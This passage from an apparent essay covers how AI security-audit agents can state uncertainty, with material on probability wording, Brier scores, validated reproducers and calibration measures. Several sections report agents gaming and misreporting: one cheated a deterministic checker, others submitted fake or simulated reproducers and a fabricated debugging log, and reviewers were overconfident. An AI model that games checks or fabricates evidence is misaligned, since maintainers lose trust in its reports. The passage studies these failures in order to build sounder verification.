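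Wintle and colleagues measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) objected that this measure penalised precision. Somebody who took "likely" to mean 60–75% would score 60%, although that range lies entirely within the official 55–80%. Mandel and Irwin reanalysed the data with a measure that gives such a person 100%.

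| Where the range appeared | Overlap (Wintle and colleagues) | Overlap (Mandel and Irwin) | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| In a linked table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Under the mouse pointer | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| In brackets beside the word | 66% | 82% | 82% |

Brackets do much better on both measures, although the measures differ on how bad the misunderstanding is. They cut the share of best estimates outside the official range from 41% to 18%. The table failed mainly because people didn't open it. Only 47% of those who had the link clicked on it, and those who did looked at it for an average of two statements out of eight. Maintainers with a queue of reports probably wouldn't use a table more often, so each finding needs its range next to the word.

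People also disagreed more about "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than about "likely" and "very likely". The standard deviation of their best estimates was about 21 percentage points for the negative words and 13 for the positive ones. An agent that reports unlikely problems therefore has even more reason to give a number. People who were better with numbers stayed closer to the official ranges, so software engineers might do better than the public, but the effect was moderate.

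### What rounding costs

If numbers are clearer than words, how precise should they be? Friedman and colleagues studied 888,328 forecasts of world events that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The forecasts covered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it doesn't. They then rounded every forecast to the midpoint of a band, as if the forecaster had used a word instead of a number, and calculated how much worse the scores became.

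| Bands | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, as in Directive 203 | 0.7% worse | 6.1% worse |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% worse | 40.4% worse |
| Three, such as low, moderate and high | 11.8% worse | 236.1% worse |
| Two, such as likely and unlikely | 31.4% worse | 562.0% worse |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their percentage losses look large partly because their errors were small to begin with and partly because a few questions raise the averages. Their median loss was 1.7% with the directive's bands and 54.7% with three bands.

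For most people, then, the directive's seven words lose almost no information. Three levels lose a good deal, so an audit tool should have more than high, medium and low confidence if its underlying estimates are any good. Comparing the two seven-band scales suggests that much of the value comes from separating probabilities near 0% and 100%. Equal bands treat 88% and 99% alike, while the directive separates them. Among 100 findings, about 12 would be false alarms at 88% confidence and about one at 99%.

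Two features of the study limit its use to auditors. Participants all gave numbers, which the researchers then rounded, so the study measures the information lost by rounding, not whether people think better in numbers. The questions were also about the future, whereas an audit finding describes existing code. Friedman and colleagues expect people to make finer distinctions about the present than about the future, but they had no data to test this.

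### Do numbers promise too much?

The British government uses words because a figure such as 55% would look too precise, since most intelligence judgments don't come from quantitative data. Friedman and colleagues quote a textbook in which Mark Lowenthal asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". The objection is stronger for AI agents than for people, because a model can write "73%" as easily as "about 70%", and the figure looks the same whether it comes from a long record or from no evidence.

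Rounding the tournament's forecasts usually made them worse, even though it might have helped by restraining overconfidence. The extra detail in the forecasts was therefore meaningful. In a partial exception, rounding the most extreme forecasts into equal bands slightly improved the median score for forecasters as a whole, though it worsened the average. So the critics have a point about people who claim near-certainty without the skill to justify it. Barbara Mellers, one of Friedman's co-authors, accepts in comments published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision "can be real", but objects that coarse scales discard the beliefs of the most accurate forecasters.

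Words also don't let analysts avoid choosing a number. Friedman and colleagues point out that anyone picking a word from an official scale must already decide where the judgment falls on it. To choose between "likely" and "very likely" under Directive 203, an analyst has to decide whether the probability is above 80%, and readers can't tell from the word how close the estimate was to that cutoff.

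Probability words can also imply advice that the writer didn't intend. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that verbal probabilities conveyed implicit recommendations more clearly than probability, while numbers did the opposite. Calling a problem "unlikely" suggests that it can be ignored, but a 20% chance that strangers can read every patient's records is worth an afternoon's work. The experiments give less support to the idea that numbers make a forecaster more credible. Numbers helped credibility when a low-probability forecast proved inaccurate, hurt it when one proved accurate, and made no difference for high-probability forecasts.

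Vague language is useful to people trying to persuade others. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) reports two experiments in which people who had to communicate numerical estimates used language strategically to persuade their audience. Someone hoping for a bug bounty has the same motive. They could also exaggerate with numbers, but a record of exaggerated numbers is easy to expose.

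Resistance to using numbers seems to fade with experience. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit whose analysts, between 2004 and 2011, added numbers to their words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts disliked this at first because they feared readers would mistake the numbers for scientific calculations, but they got used to it.

The best way to avoid false precision is to give a number only as precise as the evidence supports. About three-quarters of the tournament's forecasts were multiples of five percentage points, although forecasters could choose any whole number. Budescu recommends printing a range with every probability word and letting authors narrow it when the evidence is good enough, for example to "likely (65–75%)". An agent could narrow the range for the double booking, where it has a record of 120 verdicts, but should leave it wide for the patient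 records.

### One finding rewritten

Here is how an agent might report the patient-records finding in the confident prose that maintainers often receive:

> The export page lacks authentication, so any attacker on the internet can download every patient record. This vulnerability is critical and needs to be fixed immediately.

The report presents a guess about the gateway as a fact and never mentions the gateway. A better version would separate the parts:

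| Part | Rewritten finding |
|---|---|
| Claim | In version 4.2, as installed at the clinic on 2 November, a person outside the clinic's network can download patient records from the export page without logging in. |
| Probability | Likely (55–80%). Best estimate 70%. |
| Analytic confidence | Low. The agent read the page's code and found no login check. It could not read the gateway's settings and has no track record on findings of this kind. |
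| Evidence that would change the estimate | If the gateway blocks outsiders, 2%. If it lets them through, 98%. |
| Test | Request the export page from outside the network without logging in. The claim is true if the reply contains a patient record. |

"Critical" was removed because it describes severity, which needs its own entry. The line about evidence follows Directive 203, under which analysts should identify, where appropriate, what would change their judgments.

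That line also reveals what the agent has assumed. Today's estimate should equal the average of the two later ones, weighted by how likely each is. If *g* is the chance that the gateway lets outsiders through, then:

0.98*g* + 0.02(1 − *g*) = 0.70

This gives a *g* of about 0.71, so the agent has assumed a 71% chance that a gateway it has never seen is open. A technician who knows the clinic's network might put that chance at 30%. Substituting 0.30 for *g* lowers the probability of the finding to about 31%. The technician can make this correction without reading the program's code, which wasn't possible with the original report.

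A reviewer can judge how well a finding is written up before anyone tests it. Directive 203 has nine standards for this, which cover sources, assumptions and alternative explanations as well as uncertainty. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman ran two experiments in which people used the standards to evaluate reports on invented reasoning problems. The evaluators had no training in the first experiment and basic training in the second. Their evaluations were "at least fairly reliable", meaning different people gave reasonably similar scores, and even novices' scores correlated at least moderately with those of experts. Training improved both results. But the results depended heavily on how the researchers combined the scores for the separate standards, so a team that adopts such a checklist should decide in advance how to combine the scores.

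The experiments covered all nine standards together, not just the one on probability, and they didn't test whether better-scoring reports were more often correct. A judgment can follow the format and still be wrong. For example, *R0002/2026-03-13/C001* (2026), a fact-check on a personal website, gives a probability range, a separate "high" confidence level and a reason for that level. But it states that "remote" is not a term in Directive 203, although the directive lists it.

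### Scoring the estimates later

Once someone at the clinic runs the test, the patient-records finding gets a Brier score. An estimate of 70% scores 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false. The original report's wording amounted to an estimate of 100%, which scores a perfect 0 if the claim is true and the worst possible 1 if it is false.

A single score reveals little, because even a good estimate can score badly by chance. Suppose an agent gives 40 findings a probability of 70% each, and maintainers eventually judge 28 of them to be true. The agent is perfectly calibrated on these findings, and its average Brier score is 0.21. If it had given each finding 100%, the average would have been 0.30.

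Now suppose that another agent reports the same 40 findings but gives 90% to 20 of them, of which 18 are true, and 50% to the other 20, of which 10 are true. This agent is also perfectly calibrated, but its average Brier score is 0.17 because it separates the findings that are more likely to be true from the rest, which helps maintainers decide what to look at first. The Brier score rewards this separation as well as calibration.

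Forty verdicts are still a small sample. Even if each finding had a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others, the number of true ones could easily be anywhere from 22 to 34. Maintainers should be slow to conclude from so few verdicts that an agent's 70% really means 60% or 80%.

They also need to check some findings they would normally ignore. If they check only findings the agent rates above 80%, they won't learn whether the ones it calls "unlikely" are true 30% of the time, as might be expected from its numbers, or 3%. They can estimate this by checking a small random sample from each band.

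## Accepting only findings that can be reproduced

Maintainers who are given the probability that a finding is true still have to check whether it is. Under the third proposal, the auditor does this checking. A finding counts only once someone other than the agent has made the problem happen, usually with a reproducer, an input or script that triggers the problem again.

Accepting only reproducible findings appeals to anyone with a backlog. Anthropic writes in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its models found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months, but its staff could review only about 6,000. Confidence grades would rank the other 23,000 without establishing whether any of them are real. A CyberScoop article that quotes Cloudflare's security chief Grant Bourzikas describes AI reports full of speculation and qualifiers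 that people then have to follow up.

### Why a good detector can raise mostly false alarms

Vulnerabilities are rare, so an agent that examines a lot of sound code will raise mostly false alarms unless it is extremely accurate. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt illustrates the problem with a medical test in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (2025), a talk on XBOW's security agents. The test is right 99% of the time, both for people who have a disease and for people who don't, and one person in 10,000 has it. Among a million people, the test catches 99 of the 100 who are ill but also flags 9,999 who are healthy, so a positive result has only about a 1% chance of being right.

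The test's likelihood ratio is 99, far higher than the second agent's 8 in the first section's example. To raise a probability from one in 10,000 to 90%, the ratio would have to be about 90,000. An agent's opinion is unlikely to have a ratio that high, but a test that is almost impossible to pass by luck can.

The figure of one in 10,000 is only an illustration, and the argument applies to raw candidates, not to those left after good filtering. About 90% of those left are true for the best systems in Lbath and colleagues' survey.

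Letting agents run commands to confirm their own findings didn't solve the problem in 2025. In one of Dolan-Gavitt's examples, an agent tried to read a server's password file, but a quoting mistake in its command made it read the one on its own machine instead.

### How a program can check the evidence

XBOW addressed this by having the agent supply evidence, then checking that evidence with an ordinary program that contains no AI. The check is deterministic, meaning it follows fixed rules, so a persuasive explanation does not affect the result.

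The most reliable reproducibility test uses a canary, a long random string that testers plant where an outsider shouldn't be able to read it. An agent that returns the string must have reached it, because the chance of guessing it is negligible. The likelihood ratio is so large that the base rate of real vulnerabilities hardly affects confidence in the finding.

In the invoice program from the section on the Admiralty Code, customers could supposedly open each other's invoices. To check this, testers could create two customers, put a canary string on one customer's invoice and give the agent the other's login. If the agent returned the canary, they could accept the finding despite the agent's poor record on access checks. XBOW found a flaw of this general kind in Redmine, a project management program, by manually planting canaries.

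Testers can't plant anything in a system that someone else runs, so the program has to repeat what the agent did and observe the effect. For example, if an agent reports that a web address makes a site run an outsider's script, the program opens the address in a browser and watches for a harmless message.

These checks are easier to cheat, and Dolan-Gavitt describes three occasions when a model did so. In one, the checking program didn't verify the type of address it received, and the model submitted an address that produced the message without involving the site. A deterministic check with a gap like this will pass the same false evidence every time. A "validated" finding is therefore one that passed the checking program, and readers need to know what that program tests.

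The method works at scale. XBOW ran its agents against web applications from a public library of packaged software and reported 174 vulnerabilities, with about 650 more issues pending. Finding maintainers and sending them reports was the hardest part to automate.

### Microsoft's MDASH

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed*, published in May 2026, describes a harness with the codename MDASH, which runs more than 100 specialised agents on several models. It works in five stages:

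1. **Prepare.** The harness indexes the code and uses past changes to work out where an attacker might get in.
2. **Scan.** Auditor agents raise candidates, each looking for a particular kind of flaw.
3. **Validate.** Other agents argue for and against each candidate.
4. **Deduplicate.** The harness merges candidates that describe the same flaw.
5. **Prove.** Agents build an input that should trigger the flaw and run the program on it.

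Taesoo Kim, who leads the Microsoft lab behind this work, explains the debate in *From research to reality*. Developers often respond to a report by saying the behaviour is intended, so one agent takes the developer's side and another takes the attacker's. If they can't agree, MDASH marks the finding as less certain and spends more effort checking it. Although the pipeline is built around proof, it still grades findings along the way to decide where to direct that effort.

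For a program that displays PDFs, the proof would be a PDF that crashes it, and any developer can open the file and see the crash. But MDASH attempts a proof only "where the bug class admits it", and a proof may need specialist knowledge. Microsoft had to write a plugin that could build valid log files to test findings in the Windows component that manages them. The plugin partly explains why MDASH rediscovered 96% of that component's past flaws. Microsoft says that a candidate finding without a proof in practice joins the backlog awaiting triage.

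The harness has also produced results on code that Microsoft doesn't control. Zhang (2026), in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, counts 33 public vulnerability records and 38 merged fixes from the 59 reports Microsoft's researchers sent to kernel developers.

*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, November 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and its parent company Microsoft reduced thousands of raw MDASH findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, gives more detail. A Microsoft security model did the first scan, and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven researchers then confirmed each problem by hand and worked out a fix, spending about two days on each project. By 15 November 2026, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 problems and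 released 14 of the fixes.

That is already 56%, compared with the 5 to 26% of bulk reports that led to a fix in Lbath and colleagues' survey. The comparison somewhat favours the pilot, because all six projects receive money from a GitHub security fund and the reports came with proposed fixes. The other 44 reports are not necessarily false, since maintainers may not have got to them yet. The final check depended on seven specialists, so the pilot is better evidence for careful human review than for automatic proof. A maintainer of Netty, one of the six projects, told the organisers that the bottleneck was now fixing vulnerabilities rather than finding them, because fixes depended on maintainers' limited time.

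### A symbolic tool and direct reading compared

Unlike fuzzing, symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, like *x* in an equation, and uses a solver to look for a value that would break a stated rule. Somebody has to write the rules first, and the tool can't follow code that calls a database unless it has a model of that database. In *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution*, Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent supply the rules and the models for CrossHair, a symbolic tool for Python.

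They ran the system on 1.16 million lines of code from 11 web applications. CrossHair flagged 1,609 functions, but a second agent judged that only 226 (14%) contained a real bug. Most of the rest were false alarms, because the simplified database could return values that a real one never would. An agent then wrote a test for each remaining bug and ran it on the unmodified application.

This produced 1,050 reproduced bugs. CrossHair found 221 of them, and the agent had noticed the other 829 while reading the code to write the rules. For comparison, the researchers asked the same model, Claude Opus 5.5, to look for bugs in the same files directly, without the symbolic tool, which produced 1,824 reproduced bugs at a lower cost.

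| How the pipeline found the bug | Reproduced | In functions that direct reading also flagged | Missed by direct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossHair | 221 | 148 | 73 |
| Agent writing rules | 829 | 590 | 239 |
| Total | 1,050 | 738 | 312 |

Direct reading missed a third of the bugs CrossHair found, and using both methods yielded 17% more bugs than direct reading alone. The true overlap may be smaller than the table shows, because Granberry and colleagues counted a match whenever both methods reported a bug in the same function, without checking that it was the same bug. They also counted those 738 matches towards direct reading's total without separately reproducing the bugs as direct reading had reported them.

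The two methods found different kinds of bugs. CrossHair mostly found crashes on odd inputs, such as an empty list or a very long password. Direct reading found more wrong outputs, which are harder to prove. A test can show that a function returns 12, but calling that a bug depends on whether the agent understood correctly that it should return 10.

### Why someone else has to run the reproducer

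The fabricated HTTP/3 report that curl received in May 2025 included output from a debugging session that never took place. In *AnyPoC*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how readily agents produce worthless proofs. They collected 96 true and 96 false bug reports about seven large programs, including Firefox and SQLite, and asked two coding agents to write a working reproducer for each report or say that this was impossible.

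The agents almost always submitted something, but their failed attempts included programs that imitated the software without running it and programs that crashed for unrelated reasons. The researchers' own system, AnyPoC, has a separate agent check each reproducer without seeing the first agent's reasoning. The checker runs the reproducer in a fresh environment and is instructed to trust its own results over any log it receives.

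The last column below is the likelihood ratio, calculated from the study's counts, when a system says it has a working reproducer.

| System | True reports "reproduced" | False reports "reproduced" | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | 94 of 96 | 92 of 96 | 1.0 |
| Codex alone | 87 of 96 | 82 of 96 | 1.1 |
| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 68 of 96 | 14 of 96 | 4.9 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 63 of 96 | 4 of 96 | 15.8 |

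An agent's statement that it had reproduced a bug was, by itself, almost no evidence that the bug was real. An independent rerun was strong but not conclusive evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 15.8, it raises the probability that a finding is real from 5% to about 45%.

The test favoured AnyPoC because half of the false reports were ones it had already rejected. But AnyPoC rejected 40 and 47 of the 48 false reports from other people, so its advantage is real. The models in the table are about a year old, and newer ones may report their failures more reliably.

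In wider use, AnyPoC helped three researchers reduce about 2,700 candidates to 121 new bugs, of which developers confirmed 108. Developers also adopted 46 of the reproducers as permanent tests, which they could not have done with a confidence grade.

Rerunning a script isn't enough to confirm a finding if the script's own output is the only test of success. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, reran a published set of 102 AI-driven reproductions of known vulnerabilities. For 30 that appeared to work, Chen ran the same script on a version of the software that was supposed to contain the fix, and 20 still signalled the vulnerability. Of 19 tested on harmless input, 7 did too. One script crashed the encryption library OpenSSL by passing an empty value to an internal function, which would crash any version. The script included a comment that it was simulating the vulnerability.

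Some of Chen's supposedly fixed versions came from old package sources that had no fix, so the count of 20 cases that failed the fixed-version test is probably too high. All the cases also came from one benchmark. Even so, the scripts' own success messages barely distinguished the cases that passed from those that failed. They appeared in 6 of the 10 that passed and 11 of the 20 that failed, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1.

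Maintainers can run similar checks on a new finding. They can try the reproducer on harmless input straight away and, once they have written a fix, confirm that the problem disappears. A grade is useful here if it records which of these checks someone has done. "The agent reports a crash" and "a maintainer reproduced the crash on version 4.2, and harmless input did not cause it" warrant very different probabilities, even if both reports include the same script.

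### Faults that occur only in a test

Fuzzing a library requires a small test driver that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the library's functions. AI systems now write these drivers, as well as people. If a driver crashes because it misuses the library, anyone can reproduce the crash, but the fault is in the driver.

False alarms are common. According to *FuzzAgent* (2026), 94% to nearly 100% of the crashes from three earlier systems were false alarms, compared with 20% after its own automated triage. The system in *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) found 15 real bugs and 43 false crashes. Many of the false crashes occurred because the driver called internal functions without the setup they require.

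*Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) reports that researchers offered AI-written drivers and bug reports to the maintainers of 50 projects, and 58% never replied. The main concern among those who did reply was trust, because earlier tools had sent them many crash traces that looked genuine but came from faulty drivers.

Granberry and colleagues found the same weakness in web applications. One of them reviewed 100 of the reproduced bugs without knowing which method had found each, and judged 71 to be real. Most of the rejected ones were intended behaviour or couldn't occur in practice, often because the user interface blocks the input. The reviewer accepted 82% of the bugs that a test triggered through a public entry point of the running application, but just 4 of the 18 that appeared only when a test called the function directly.

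So a reproducer should start where a user or attacker would start. When it can't, a grade can cover the missing step. Suppose somebody reproduces the invoice program's memory error by passing a malformed attachment directly to the function that reads it. The function is certainly faulty, but the upload page may reject such attachments. The report could say that the fault is confirmed and give, say, a 30% probability that a customer's attachment can reach it. (Whether the fault is then a vulnerability is a further question: of 22 security-sensitive behaviours reproduced in *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026), only one met the study's criteria.)

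A project's past decisions would help with such estimates. *FuzzAgent* suggests recording the input-size limits that a project accepts and the kinds of report it declines, and giving them to the agent that analyses crashes.

### True findings that fail the test

A stricter check accepts fewer false findings but rejects more true ones. Dolan-Gavitt gives the example of a flaw that lets outsiders read a server's files. A lenient check requires only a single well-known file, which an agent might obtain without using the flaw. A strict check requires a script that can fetch any file the tester names, but this would reject a real flaw that exposes only some of the files.

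Requiring findings to be reproduced can discard many true ones. AnyPoC gave up on 28 of the 96 true reports with one model and 33 with the other. The security firm Nethermind lost a smaller share with its tool for auditing blockchain programs. Its *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026) reports that a validation step cut the tool's recall from 74% to 67%, discarding about one in ten of the true vulnerabilities the tool had found. The benchmark can't measure how many false findings the step removed.

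AnyPoC's results suggest that a failed attempt to reproduce a finding falls well short of disproving it, yet a rule that accepts only reproduced findings treats every failure as a disproof. AnyPoC failed to reproduce about a third of true reports and nine in ten false ones, so a failed attempt multiplies the odds that a finding is true by about 0.35. A finding that started at 90% would still be at 76%, or about 80% using only the reports from other people, which avoids the bias in AnyPoC's favour. A finding that started at 5% would fall to about 2%, and a busy maintainer could reasonably drop it. Telling these two findings apart requires a probability from before the attempt.

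A failed attempt to reproduce a finding is also stronger evidence against it when a real fault would be easy to reproduce. If a technician requests the clinic's export page from outside and gets no patient record, the finding about patient records is almost certainly false. A hundred attempts to reproduce the double booking might fail only because the timing was never right, and the agent's track record on timing faults would still be the best evidence available.

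### Problems with nothing to run

Some problems are poorly suited to reproducers. Dolan-Gavitt lists missing access checks and flaws in business logic as hard to validate automatically. In the Microsoft interview, Kim adds side channels, which leak secrets through clues such as timing, and code that departs from a formal specification. Canaries also can't show whether a behaviour is intended. Many home storage devices, for example, deliberately let their users read every file.

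Design flaws can be even harder to demonstrate. Suppose the clinic keeps the log of who opened which patient's record on the same server as the booking program. An intruder who took over that server could erase the evidence. Fully demonstrating the flaw would require breaking in and erasing the log, but anyone who looks at the server's configuration can see where the log is. A report could give the log's location a probability near 100% and include a separate, less certain estimate of whether an intruder could alter the log without anyone noticing.

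Suppose a clinic requires two people to approve every change to its live system, and an agent finds 14 changes with one approval each. Another person can reproduce this finding by looking up the same 14 changes, even though there is no input to send and no crash to observe. The agent may have missed a rule that lets one person approve urgent repairs, so it could mark the finding "likely (55–80%), because the agent has not seen the rules for emergencies", and the reviewer would know to check those rules.

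Sometimes nobody can check the fact a finding depends on. The system in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) tries to write and run a reproducer for each candidate vulnerability. When it can't, it lists the unresolved conditions and states its conclusion cautiously. The claim that the invoice program's third-party component leaks encryption keys should be handled the same way. A rule that accepted only reproduced findings would delete the claim, and nobody would think to ask the supplier about it.

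## Using the agent's own confidence

An agent can estimate how likely each candidate it raises is to be true, even when the claim is about a component that the auditors can't read and so can't write a reproducer for. No team will make these estimates by hand for the 23,000 candidates that Anthropic's staff couldn't review. A track record gives every finding of one class the same probability. If an agent's memory findings have been right 90% of the time, its next hundred all start at 90%, including any that rest on a misread line of code. The agent has read the code around each candidate, so its own estimates might separate the sound ones from the rest.

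The usual objection is that models are overconfident. Supporters can reply that a consistent bias can be largely corrected once outcomes are known. If findings that an agent scores at 90% prove true 60% of the time, readers can treat its next 90% as 60%. But this is useful only if the agent scores true findings higher than false ones, and experimental results are weaker on that than on correcting the bias.

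### Measuring confidence on ten findings

Suppose an agent reports ten findings about the clinic's booking program. It gives five of them 90% confidence, and four of those are true. It gives the other five 70%, and one of those is true.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the scores are from the results. Researchers sort the findings into bins by score, usually ten bins of equal width. In each bin they take the gap between the average score and the share of findings that are true. They then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the findings:

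ECE = Σ (findings in bin ÷ all findings) × |share true − average score|

Here the gaps are 0.10 and 0.50 and each bin holds half the findings, so the ECE is 0.30. The average Brier score for the ten findings is:

(4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 1 × 0.3² + 4 × 0.7²) ÷ 10 = 0.29

Lower is better on both measures. Suppose a second agent assigns 50% confidence to all ten findings. Since half are true, its ECE is zero and its Brier score is 0.25, both better than the first agent's. But a maintainer with time for only five findings should prefer the first agent, because four of the five findings it rated 90% are true, while five picked at random would include two or three true ones.

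A third measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), captures this difference. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true finding has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The ten findings can be paired, one true with one false, in 25 ways. The first agent scores the true finding higher in 16 pairs and gives both the same score in eight, so its AUROC is (16 + 4) ÷ 25, or 0.80.

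| Scores on the ten findings | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five, 70% on five | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 50% on all ten | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| First agent corrected to 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

The last row replaces each of the first agent's scores with the share of findings that proved true at that score. The correction removes the calibration error but leaves the AUROC unchanged. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) explains why by splitting the Brier score into parts. One part, 0.13 in the example, comes from attaching the wrong probability to each score, and a correction can remove it. The remaining 0.16 comes from chance and from information that the score doesn't contain, so relabelling the scores can't reduce it.

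The paper's own example is a model that assigns 80% confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time, but whose errors all come from confusing minutes with hours. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though anyone who looked for time conversions could predict every failure.

Real confidence scores can resemble the lazy agent's. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) calibrated the token probabilities of a small coding model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on Python tasks. The ECE was 0.002, which looks excellent, but the AUROC was only 0.52. The model solved 36% of the tasks, and the calibrated score was little better than assigning 36% to every task.

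### Where the number can come from

The simplest method is to ask the agent how confident it is. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) had models write code, then asked each model in a separate request for the probability that its code was secure, along with a reason. This works with any model and takes only one extra request. But being good at a task doesn't make a model good at estimating its own reliability. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 leading models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models had worse Brier scores than calibrated random guessing, which scored 0.1875.

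Token probabilities give a confidence score without the agent having to state one. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token it might write next. Averaging the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives a score for the whole text. However, this score measures how predictable the wording is, and "The export page has no login check" is an equally natural sentence whether or not the page has one.

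*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compares 56 programs that passed their tests with 108 that failed, all written by the model CodeLlama. The average token probability was 0.962 for the programs that passed and 0.956 for those that failed. The gap was larger for the least confident tenth of the tokens, at 0.703 for passing programs and 0.651 for failing ones, so averaging over all tokens can hide much of the difference.

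Token probabilities can still be useful for ranking answers. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens separates right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. But many commercial services don't provide token probabilities.

Agreement across repeated runs needs no special access. If an agent audits the booking program ten times and reports the double booking in seven runs, the finding gets 70%. Ten runs cost ten times as much as one, and a model that misunderstands the gateway in one run may well misunderstand it in the others. (Agreement between different models raises its own questions.)

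Siddiq and colleagues report an ECE of almost zero for a method of this kind, but they calculated the confidence from the outcomes it was supposed to predict, which an auditor doesn't have. They generated 20 programs for each task, ran security tests on all of them, and used the share that passed as the confidence for each program. All 20 programs therefore got the same score, so it couldn't be used to pick out the secure ones.

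#### Using the whole run

An agent may misread a file early in an audit and then reason confidently from the mistake. A score based only on the final report would miss this. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) therefore uses 48 features calculated from the token probabilities of the entire run. They include how confidence changes between steps, how unstable it is within a step, how confident the agent is in the first and last steps, and how long the run is. A logistic model fitted to past runs with known outcomes converts a weighted sum of these features into a probability.

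On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the method had an ECE of 0.031, compared with 0.656 for the agent's stated confidence. The AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644, so most of the improvement came from matching the agent's low success rate. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the AUROC rose more, from 0.593 to 0.706.

Features of the whole run can also predict success merely because they reflect its length. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) took the geometric mean of the confidence that GPT-5.1 stated at each step of simulated household tasks. This gave an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96, depending on the prompt. But dividing one by the number of steps, without using any confidence, gave 0.96 to 0.99, because failed runs were longer. A long audit may mean that the agent is lost or that the flaw involves several files,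 so anyone using such a score should first compare it with run length alone.

#### Probing the model's internal activity

While a model works, it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers in its internal layers. A probe is a small separate model that tries to predict success from those numbers. Mammen and colleagues build theirs in four steps:

1. Record the final layer's numbers at the end of each action the agent takes.
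2. Average them over the run and compress the result to 64 numbers.
3. Fit a logistic model that predicts success from those 64 numbers, using runs with known outcomes.
4. Convert its output into a calibrated probability.

They tested three small open-weight coding models on command-line, database and Python tasks. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for calibrated token probabilities. It also beat the whole-run method of Zhang and colleagues in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. This is the best evidence that a model's internal activity contains information about success that its output doesn't show. However, the probe requires access to the model's internals, which most customers of commercial models don't have.

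#### Training the agent to give better numbers

A developer can also train the agent to state confidence that matches its results. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), the model Qwen2.5-7B attempts each household task in a simulator six times and states its confidence *c* that it will succeed at every step. After an attempt ends, each step receives a reward based on 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. On average, this reward is highest when *c* equals the true probability of success.

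Training cut the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the roughly 6% of steps that belonged to successful attempts. Hathidara attributes much of the improvement to the agent learning this base rate. The agent also got better at separating successes from failures, as the AUROC in the first three steps of a run rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

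The improvement was mostly in recognising which tasks the agent would fail. In the household simulator, telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task did not measurably improve, although it did improve early in the run in a second environment of text games. Similarly, training might teach an audit agent only that its reports of missing access checks are usually wrong, which maintainers can already learn from its track record. They need it to tell which of these reports are sound.

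### How overconfident agents are

The clearest measurements come from coding. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave agents 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of difficult changes to real software. A second agent running on the same model then reviewed each patch and estimated the probability that it was correct. This reviewer could read the code but not run the tests. In another version, the reviewer had to look for bugs in the patch before estimating.

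| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate, ordinary review | Average estimate, bug search | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% | 0.58 | 0.55 |

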